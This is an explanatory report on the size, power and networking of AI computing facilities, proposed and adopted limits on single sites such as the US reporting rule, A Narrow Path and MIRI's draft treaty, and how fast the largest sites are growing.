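# Limits on the size and interconnect of single AI computing facilities

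## What makes up an AI computing facility, and how does its size limit training?

An AI computing facility, or AI data centre, is a building or group of buildings that houses processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. Developers train the most capable models by running tens or hundreds of thousands of these processors on a single job for months. Some proposed international agreements on AI would therefore limit how many processors one site may hold, how much electricity it may draw, or how fast the links between its processors may be. Such a per-site limit can be a ceiling, which forbids larger sites, or a registration threshold, which allows them if the operator declares them and accepts monitoring.

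### From chip to campus

The basic component is the accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind modern AI. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units. Analysts use one Nvidia model, the H100, as a yardstick. It can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a site with the computing rate of 50,000 H100s has 50,000 "H100-equivalents", whatever chips it contains. A chip's speed depends on the precision, which is the number of binary digits it uses to store each number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, notes that chips typically run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

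A server holds a few accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A rack is a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds a stack of servers. In one current Nvidia design that Microsoft uses for OpenAI's workloads, 18 units in a rack hold 72 GPUs. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer by the research group Epoch AI, puts the power draw of a 72-GPU rack at over 100 kilowatts, about ten times that of a rack in a data centre without AI hardware.

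Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat, more than fans can carry away. Operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, the liquid passes its heat to water, and large chillers outside the building or on its roof release the heat into the air. Epoch AI estimates that a facility draws 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs draw at peak, so the GPUs account for about two fifths of the site's power. The rest of the server multiplies the GPUs' draw by 1.53, network switches and other computing equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply the result by 1.4.

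An AI computing facility gets its electricity from the public grid, from power plants on the site (often gas turbines), or from both, usually with diesel generators in reserve. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify AI agreements, gives a rule of thumb of 10 megawatts for a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each.

Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has three buildings totalling 1.2 million square feet on 315 acres, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. Training clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs often need several buildings, and *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta joins nearby buildings into a single network. In its catalogue, Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometres apart. By that definition, the largest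 known site by computing rate is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

### Three tiers of network

Accelerators working on one model have to exchange data constantly, and how fast they can do so depends heavily on how far apart they are. Engineers call the links within a rack the "scale-up" network and the links between racks the "scale-out" network. Long-distance fibre connects sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes all three kinds of link for the Fairwater sites. In 2025, Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud business, put the capacity of its long-distance AI network at up to 400 terabits a second.

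| Tier | What it joins | Typical bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | 72 GPUs | 1.8 terabytes a second for each GPU |
| Within a site | Racks, rows and buildings | 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second for each GPU |
| Between sites | Campuses in different regions | Up to 400 terabits a second for a whole company network |

The units hide how steep the drop is. On the quoted figures, a GPU has 18 times as much bandwidth inside its rack as it has to the rest of the site. If 100,000 GPUs shared the whole of the 400-terabit network equally, each would have 4 gigabits a second, one two-hundredth of what it has inside the site. (No operator would share it out that way, but the comparison gives the scale.)

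Delay also grows with distance. Si and colleagues report that in Meta's network, a message to another rack in the same zone of a building takes 7 times as long as one within the rack. A message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and one to another building takes 30 times as long. Over longer distances, the speed of light becomes the main cause of delay. Signals in fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so 1,000 kilometres takes 5 milliseconds. In *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance*, McClure, Wilson and colleagues (2026) assume a delay of one microsecond for a single link inside a data centre, which is 1/5,000 as long. Microsoft built its Atlanta site on two storeys partly to shorten the cables.

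### Operations, rates and the compute formula

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip or site can do per second. A limit on a site restricts this rate, but a developer needs a certain total number of FLOP to train a given model, which people in the field call "training compute".

Time connects the two. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should estimate training compute under EU law, give this formula:

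**training compute = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a real workload achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation is usually 20% to 60% for language models, and a leading training run usually lasts two to four months.

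A site with 100,000 H100s has a combined peak rate of 100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴, or about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, therefore comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and its training data. It is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) × the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). By this formula, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model of one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

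The result is an approximation. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and it counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can get up to twice the FLOP from the same building. Doubling the chips does not automatically double the training, because large runs normally stop whenever a single GPU fails. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, found that at Meta a cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes and needs up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Their method restarts only the affected part of the cluster, which raises this to 80%. If the 35% in the worked example applies only to the hours when training advances, then 100 calendar days yield about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with this method and 1.3 × 10²⁶ without it.

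### How a run divides among chips

No single chip can hold a leading model, let alone train it in a reasonable time, so developers split the work across many chips. They do this in three main ways, which put very different loads on the network.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different share of the training data. After each step, the groups exchange gradients, which are corrections to the parameters, and add them together so that all copies stay identical. This exchange, called synchronisation, moves a great deal of data, but much of it can happen while the chips calculate. It happens only once per step, about every 20 seconds in the Meta runs that Salpekar and colleagues describe.

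Pipeline parallelism splits a neural network by layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. One group of chips holds the first few layers and another holds the next few. Intermediate results pass only between neighbouring groups, which keeps the traffic simple.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within a single layer. Most of that arithmetic is multiplication of very large matrices, so each chip can take a slice. At every layer, the chips have to combine their partial results before the next layer can begin, both when data passes forward through the model and when corrections pass back. A model with a hundred layers needs hundreds of these exchanges for each batch of data. The chips often sit idle during an exchange, so any delay lengthens the run. If each exchange took 5 milliseconds, 300 of them would add 1.5 seconds of idle time to every batch. Developers therefore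 keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links they have, usually those inside a server or rack.

Large training runs combine all three kinds of split. Meta's engineers keep each copy of the model, spread over thousands of GPUs, inside one building and send only the gradients between buildings. The outermost split, between copies of the model, tolerates distance best, which matters a lot for any rule that counts chips at each site separately.

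### Training and inference

Training produces a model, and inference runs it for users. Users' requests don't depend on each other, so an operator can serve millions of them on many separate groups of chips, each just big enough to hold a copy of the model. These groups need fast links inside them but hardly any between them. Erben and colleagues conclude that smaller, scattered hubs can handle inference more efficiently, and that very large clusters are useful mainly for training.

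Distance from the user also matters little for inference. Epoch AI estimates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes roughly ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. If this is right, a per-site limit would mostly constrain training and have little effect on inference.

Microsoft describes training as a range of workloads with different requirements, though it used to be one monolithic job. In reinforcement learning, for example, a developer has the model attempt many tasks and trains it on the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts is effectively inference, and it can take up a large part of the computing.

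### The case for limiting the site

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that limiting what complex and unpredictable software can do worldwide looks close to impossible, whereas the computing power behind it is much easier to control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for regulating compute that recur in this literature. Training requires physical infrastructure with a heavy power draw that outsiders can detect, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and FLOP provides a number they can write into a rule.

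By this formula, a cap on the size of a single site forces a developer to accept a slower training run or a smaller one. If a treaty held every site to 10,000 H100s, the run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1,000 days at 35% utilisation instead of 100. Developers would be unlikely to wait that long, and Erben and colleagues report a common view that training runs will probably never exceed a year. In one year the smaller site could do about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

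Large sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them in aerial and satellite images by their backup generators and outdoor cooling equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to conceal, and *How to Catch a GPU* describes those with 10,000 as still mostly detectable.

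These two arguments support different ceilings. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep a year-long run below that threshold, the ceiling would have to be about 900 H100s. A facility of that size draws roughly one megawatt and is far too small for satellites to be of much help in detecting it. A ceiling high enough for easy detection would allow runs well above the EU's threshold. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a ceiling set as a fixed number of chips would become less restrictive over time.

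A facility's size limits training only if the training has to happen at one site. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls high-bandwidth links essential for training leading models with current techniques. Epoch AI, writing before any gigawatt-scale site had opened, expected with low confidence that companies would keep each training run on one site for about two more years. Microsoft, however, says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, and that it has built its long-distance network to join several. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, lists training spread over many small sites as one of the main ways a dangerous model could escape limits on single facilities.

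The other assumption is that inspectors can measure a site, which requires agreement on where it ends and what is inside. Epoch AI's 10-kilometre rule groups neighbouring buildings together even if no cable joins them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls a cluster "large-scale" if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even if those chips are spread across many locations.

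## Which limits on facility size have been proposed or adopted?

In October 2023 the United States government required owners of AI computing clusters above a set size to report them. It dropped the rule fifteen months later. Researchers have since drafted international agreements that include stricter limits. Some governments have also restricted data centres because they strain power grids.

### The American reporting rule

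President Joe Biden's executive order 14110 on AI told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster, but it did not cap cluster size. The reports had to give the cluster's location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order covered machines in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training and network links of more than 100 gigabits a second.

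At 16-bit precision, 10²⁰ operations a second is the peak rate of about 101,000 H100s. The order did not name a precision, though, so a company that counted 8-bit operations would have reached the threshold with about 50,000. Developers also had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A site at the cluster threshold could finish such a run in 33 days at 35% utilisation, so the two reporting requirements would have applied largely to the same companies.

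In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a permanent version with quarterly reports. The proposal kept the 10²⁰ figure and raised the networking figure to 300 gigabits a second. Links inside current training sites are faster than either networking figure, so the change would hardly have affected those sites. The bureau never finalized the proposal. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

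### Three proposed agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four set numerical thresholds, because the others deal with verification and leave the numbers open. One of the four, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP but sets no threshold for a site's computing rate. The other three set computing-rate thresholds but apply them to different things.

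*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. By the account in *How to Catch a GPU*, it would forbid processing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and require a licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. These are the peak rates of about 10,000 and 100 H100s. The plan also bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and licenses those above 10²⁵. (Miotti had earlier helped to write a shorter draft treaty, which banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP and asked states to declare "large concentrations" of advanced hardware without saying how large.)

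A site at the computing-rate ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, running at 35% utilisation, would need about nine years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP at which a ban on total training compute would apply. The ceiling would therefore constrain a developer with one site long before the ban did. The ban would matter mainly for developers who combined several sites.

The upper figure in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is ten times higher, at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. In *Chapter 8*, Aguirre applies it to "the compute rate of AI model outputs", the speed at which computation goes into an AI system's answers. The *Appendixes* define this rate as the computation that produces the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a model that runs steadily, Aguirre approximates it by the speed of the cluster that runs the model. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the figure next to the ceiling from *A Narrow Path*, as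 if both were limits on the same thing.

On this reading, the limit is about 100,000 H100s working as one AI system. An operator could presumably own a much larger site if it divided the chips among separate systems. A separate ban applies to training at 10²⁷ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s would reach in about eleven months at 35% utilisation.

Aguirre's lower figure is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. Developers would have to report the computation behind any model that ran faster than this or used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the example of implementation in Keep the Future Human, chips in a cluster with fast links and a capacity of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would also need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on how they were being used. This hardware rule is the closest the essay comes to a per-site threshold.

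The United States would introduce these rules first, then negotiate with China and other chipmaking countries over an international agency. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if that proved safe. Aguirre concedes that faster hardware would bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules, and eventually single GPUs.

The third proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, but it does not limit the size of a site. The draft also prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above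 10²² FLOP.

The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a version of the treaty text. The definitions in *Article II* cover chips that share a building as well as chips joined by a network. The limit is 16 H100s, so two servers with eight H100s each are allowed in the same building, but three are not. One Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs also exceeds the limit.

| Proposal or rule | Figure | Type of limit | H100-equivalents |
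|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Ceiling | 10,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Licence | 100 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Ceiling on the rate of an AI system | 100,000 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Reporting; remote permission for linked clusters | 1,000 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring | 16 |
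| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations a second, links above 100 Gbit/s | Reporting | 100,000 |
| US proposed rule of 2024 (never final) | 10²⁰ operations a second, links above 300 Gbit/s | Reporting | 100,000 |

The conversions assume 16-bit arithmetic and are rounded.

MIRI's draft rule and the ceiling in *A Narrow Path* would have opposite effects on how concentrated AI chips are. Under the ceiling, a company with 50,000 H100s would have to spread them over at least five sites. Under MIRI's rule, it could keep them all at one site and still own them privately if it accepted monitoring by its own government and an international agency. The rule might even require owners of small clusters to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. According to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, this would not be a great burden, since cloud customers already use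 chips remotely.

The proposals differ because MIRI relies on inspectors to stop forbidden training, so it wants the chips where inspectors can watch them. A ceiling on facility size is meant to work even when nobody is watching what the chips do, because a small site takes too long to train a large model. Distributed training therefore threatens the ceiling more directly than it threatens MIRI's scheme.

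### Why MIRI chose 16

The figure follows mainly from MIRI's limits on training. In one year, 16 H100s at 35% utilisation perform

**16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP**

At that pace, the owner of an undeclared cluster would need almost six years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's own calculation, in the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, is less comfortable. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which MIRI describes as optimistic but realistic. The same 16 chips then reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. (The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer would gain no allowance by switching to them.)

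So people with undeclared chips could easily do training that is supposed to need approval. MIRI accepts this because it thinks what 16 H100s can do in a realistic time probably carries minimal risk, as long as a separate ban on AI research stops people from finding much more efficient methods.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. Small clusters are also hard to find. MIRI is unsure whether governments could locate sites of 1,000 chips, and it expects real difficulty below 100. It says a limit of 16 would be challenging to enforce, and it chose that number partly because a lower one would be even harder. But it accepts that the threshold might have to drop to 8, which the book describes as clearly safe.

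When MIRI presented the draft, one reader objected that a limit of 16 H100s was too low. The largest training runs so far have taken about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and have not caused a catastrophe. By the reader's arithmetic, 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years for a run of that size. If the aim is to keep unmonitored groups about fifty years away from a leading model, and better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of ten, a limit of about 64 H100s would be enough.

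MIRI replied that most of the disagreement was about the training limit. The reader had measured the cluster against 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while MIRI's draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit 500 times lower. MIRI also said the calculation should assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months.

Both sides' arithmetic is correct, so the choice between 16 and 64 depends on whether the ban should start at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues defend that threshold as a precaution, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and models trained with a given amount of compute get more capable every year. The limit is strict. By their own figures, it is below the training compute of two models that anyone can already download, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

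The weak point in the reader's case is the allowance for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes about two years rather than fifty. The trend is an equal problem for MIRI's threshold of 16 chips, which would have to fall to about 5 after one year and to fewer than 2 after two to hold capabilities constant. The threshold can stay at 16 only if the ban on research works.

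MIRI also describes a more gradual way to introduce the rule. Parties could declare all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, then lower the threshold further as their intelligence services got better at finding chips. MIRI acknowledges that this would give states more time to hide chips.

### Power caps and moratoria

Governments have begun to restrict data centres for reasons largely unrelated to AI capabilities. Israel's plan is the closest to a per-site ceiling. NEWSru.co.il reports in *Управление электроэнергии ограничит мощность новых дата-центров 200 Мв* (2026) that the country's Electricity Authority intends to limit each new data centre to 200 megawatts. The Authority had already stopped processing applications for 140 days while it reviewed its policy. It planned to open the draft to public comment for three weeks from 18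 October 2026 and then publish a final version.

Developers had applied to connect data centres with a total capacity of 27,000 megawatts to the Israeli grid, although Israel can generate only 18,800 megawatts and uses 9,000 on average. The new rule would exclude all fifty applications for sites above 200 megawatts, including one for 1,100 megawatts at a former tyre factory in Hadera. Officials fear that the sudden disconnection of a very large data centre could disrupt the grid's frequency and cause widespread blackouts. They also expect the cap to leave room for more data centres.

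Two hundred megawatts is enough for about 200,000 H100-equivalents, by the rule of thumb of one kilowatt each. That is 20 times the ceiling in *A Narrow Path* and twice the old American reporting threshold. The draft would apparently also stop data centres from bypassing the grid by connecting directly to power plants. The Authority's motive is to keep generating capacity for the public, but a safety limit based on electricity would need a similar rule, because a cap on grid connections would not limit a site with its own supply.

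In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centre construction, the first to cover a whole American state (Korolov, 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*). Her order cites utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for residents. The state will use the year to study how data centres affect energy demand and to make them either pay more for electricity or supply their own. According to a tracker that Korolov cites, 127 other American jurisdictions have similar moratoria. In the first three months of 2026, opponents and officials blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

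These measures can slow the growth of AI computing, and they may well affect a large developer more than any treaty that exists only as a draft, but their purpose is local. If a company responds to New York's moratorium by building in another state, the moratorium still protects New York's grid. A limit meant to prevent dangerous AI would fail if a company moved in this way, which is why Keep the Future Human argues that such limits have to be international. The reported Israeli cap also does not restrict what a developer does with several sites. Five 200-megawatt data centres would comply even if they all worked on the same model.

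The two kinds of policy overlap somewhat. Globes' *Data centers construction will resume under strict conditions* (2026) reports that Israel will require large guarantees and scrutiny by its new AI National Directorate for new permits, so a body responsible for AI will have a say in which sites go ahead. But as of early December 2026, no government appears to have limited the size of a single site for AI safety. The American order came closest, but it only required owners to report.

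## How large are AI facilities now, and how fast are they growing?

When the American government proposed its permanent reporting rule in September 2024, the largest known AI site, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had only just reached the threshold, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, now has nearly 15 times that capacity.

Most public information on the size of AI sites comes from Epoch AI, which estimates it from satellite images, permits and company statements. For the record-holding sites, Epoch expects its estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about four times in five. It compares chips at 8-bit precision, but the number of H100-equivalents is about the same at 16-bit precision.

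### The record since 2024

| Date | Largest known site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
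| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the record facility sizes up to that point and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, which means the record doubles every seven months. The fit uses only about ten data points, all uncertain, so Epoch AI also ran 1,000 simulations that randomly shifted the sizes and dates. Most gave growth of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling time of five to ten months.

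The record has stayed on the curve since then. Extended to the end of November, the curve gives about 1.46 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the latest estimate for Colossus 2. The close match is partly luck, because the record jumps when operators switch on whole buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) documents this at a site in Indiana. Amazon began clearing land in February 2024 and had seven buildings running 16 months later. It had 11 running by December 2025, 16 by March 2026 and 18 by October. Another 14 should follow in 2028.

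According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), land clearing for the Colossus 2 site began in February 2025, and by June 2026 it was the largest AI facility in the world. If negotiators took two years to agree on a limit on facility size, a site they had never heard of could already exceed it by the time they finished.

Electricity use has grown more slowly than computing. Epoch AI finds that the record for power doubles every ten months. Newer chips do more computing per watt. Colossus 1 needed about 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in September 2024, and Colossus 2 needs about 0.84.

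### The largest sites and their plans

The power figures below are for "IT power", the capacity available to computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. The planned sizes come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and its entries for the individual sites.

| Site | Operator (main outside user) | Power now | H100-equivalents now | Planned size |
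|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (Anthropic, Cursor) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,531 MW, 1.8 million (2027) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW, 1.7 million (2028) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft (OpenAI) | 636 MW | 769,000 | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft (OpenAI) | 369 MW | 446,000 | 2,263 MW, 4.5 million (2028) |
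| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (Anthropic) | 340 MW | 280,000 | – |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 0 | 1,632 MW, 3.7 million (2028) |

A dash means Epoch AI's projections show no further stage. The figures for Colossus 1 and Fairwater Wisconsin, and the computing projection for Hyperion, date from mid-2026.

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips use more electricity for the same work. The order of the top two sites by power also depends on recent revisions. Until late November, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's power at 946 megawatts, which made New Carlisle the largest.

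Planned sizes are much less certain than present ones. Microsoft has one building in operation in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects a second for February 2027 and nine more for May 2028. The 2028 date assumes that those nine will take two years to build from the ground-levelling work seen in May 2026. The choice of chips is also uncertain, since outsiders don't know which ones an operator will install in an unfinished building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) reports a 39% cut in the projection for one site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, after the expected mix of chips changed.

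Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. OpenAI's announced 10-gigawatt lease and SpaceX's proposed 6-gigawatt campus are each several times larger than any site now running, but neither adds to the capacity developers can use today.

A facility's planned capacity can be far larger than its operating capacity. In August 2026 the Chinese company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) calls it the world's largest single AI computing facility and gives its planned capacity as 2 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 118 megawatts in operation and 48,000 H100-equivalents, about a thirtieth as many as Colossus 2.

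### How far Chinese sites lag

Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, which gives Horinger 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The Nvidia chips in the newest American sites each have about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

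Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of the size of Colossus 2. The share falls to 5.5% with Epoch AI's newer figure for Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched broadly across China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the Horinger site in early 2028, which would be 3% of the planned size of Fairwater Wisconsin. The most likely exception is a site of about one gigawatt that the AI company DeepSeek reportedly plans in Ulanqab. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, reports that the site would be partly operating in late 2027 or early 2028. Its size would depend on how many chips Huawei can supply. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*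 (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates Huawei's total output of computing capacity at roughly 4% of Nvidia's.

China's share of the world's computing is larger than its sites suggest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the country has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world total. This includes capacity that Chinese companies rent remotely through the cloud.

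These differences affect what each country would give up under a limit. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would rule out many American sites but, for now, few if any Chinese ones. An equal limit on power would favour the United States, because Horinger needs 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. At those rates, a 200-megawatt site would have about 95,000 H100-equivalents in China and nearly 240,000 in the United States.

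### What share of the world's AI chips do the largest sites hold?

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it tracked in September 2026 held about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Their capacity adds up to 13.9 million H100-equivalents in a copy of the data that the visualisation group Globaia (2026) made that month, which implies a world total of around 32 million.

Colossus 2 holds a little under 5% of that world total, and the five largest sites together hold about 15%. Both shares are probably slightly too high, because companies have installed more chips since September. Epoch AI did not track the sites that held 56% of capacity, many of which were smaller. A limit that affected only the giant sites would therefore not affect most of the world's AI chips.

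The largest sites are growing faster than AI chip sales, though. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year. If both rates held, its share of the world total would rise by about a third annually.

### How long would a generous ceiling last?

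Suppose a treaty allowed sites of up to ten times the size of today's largest, or 14.75 million H100-equivalents. At a doubling time of seven months, the record would reach the ceiling after

**7 months × log₂(10) ≈ 7 × 3.32 ≈ 23 months**

That is about November 2028. With the slowest and fastest growth rates from Epoch AI's simulations, the answer is 33 months or 17.

Known construction plans suggest growth at the slower end of the range. The fitted curve reaches about 8 million H100-equivalents by May 2028, but the largest site that Epoch AI projects for that date, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 4.5 million. If the largest site grew from Colossus 2's present size to 4.5 million by then, its size would double about every 11 months, and it would take three years from now to reach the ceiling. A site of 14.75 million H100-equivalents would also need more than 7 gigawatts, even if its chips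 were as efficient as those planned for Wisconsin. Since the largest sites take up to two years to build, work would have to start almost immediately for such a site to open in late 2028.

So 23 months is more likely too short than too long. Even three years is a short time for an international agreement, and the agreement would not have restricted any site until the record facility size reached the ceiling.

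### How many sites would a stricter ceiling affect?

Lower ceilings would affect existing sites from the first day. Epoch AI's published estimates show at least this many sites above three possible limits on IT power:

| Ceiling | Tracked sites above it |
|---|---|
| 100 MW | at least 35 |
| 200 MW | at least 17 |
| 1 GW | 2 |

The first two counts include Google's site at Pryor, Oklahoma, because a site with computing capacity of 637,000 H100-equivalents must draw well over 200 megawatts. The count for 100 megawatts is probably low, since several Google and Meta sites were due to pass that level during 2026. Of the 17 sites above 200 megawatts, 15 are in the United States, one is in Malaysia and one is in China.

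The counts also depend on what the limit measures. If it covered the whole facility, and cooling and other overheads added 20%, at least six more sites would exceed 200 megawatts, three of them in China. Abilene would reach 989 megawatts, just under the highest ceiling of one gigawatt. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time, so even the number of sites above one gigawatt is uncertain.

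*A Narrow Path* proposes a ceiling of about 10,000 H100s, far below any of these levels. A SpaceXAI cluster in a shared building in Atlanta draws only 17 megawatts, but at about 11,500 H100-equivalents it would be too large. Colossus 2 would have to shrink by more than 99%. Under any of these ceilings, governments would have to exempt existing sites or make their owners remove chips.

### What could slow the growth?

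Electricity is the most immediate obstacle. The International Energy Agency finds that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centres, as reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). The agency counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

Abilene ran into this limit early. Larry Ellison of Oracle said the site could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but people involved told the news outlet The Information that the Texas grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready several years later. Transformers, which adjust the voltage of incoming power, were so scarce that an OpenAI manager had almost considered assembling them in-house. The first 1.2 gigawatts were due by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that the site reached 824 megawatts of IT power at the start of November, or roughly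 1.2 gigawatts with cooling included.

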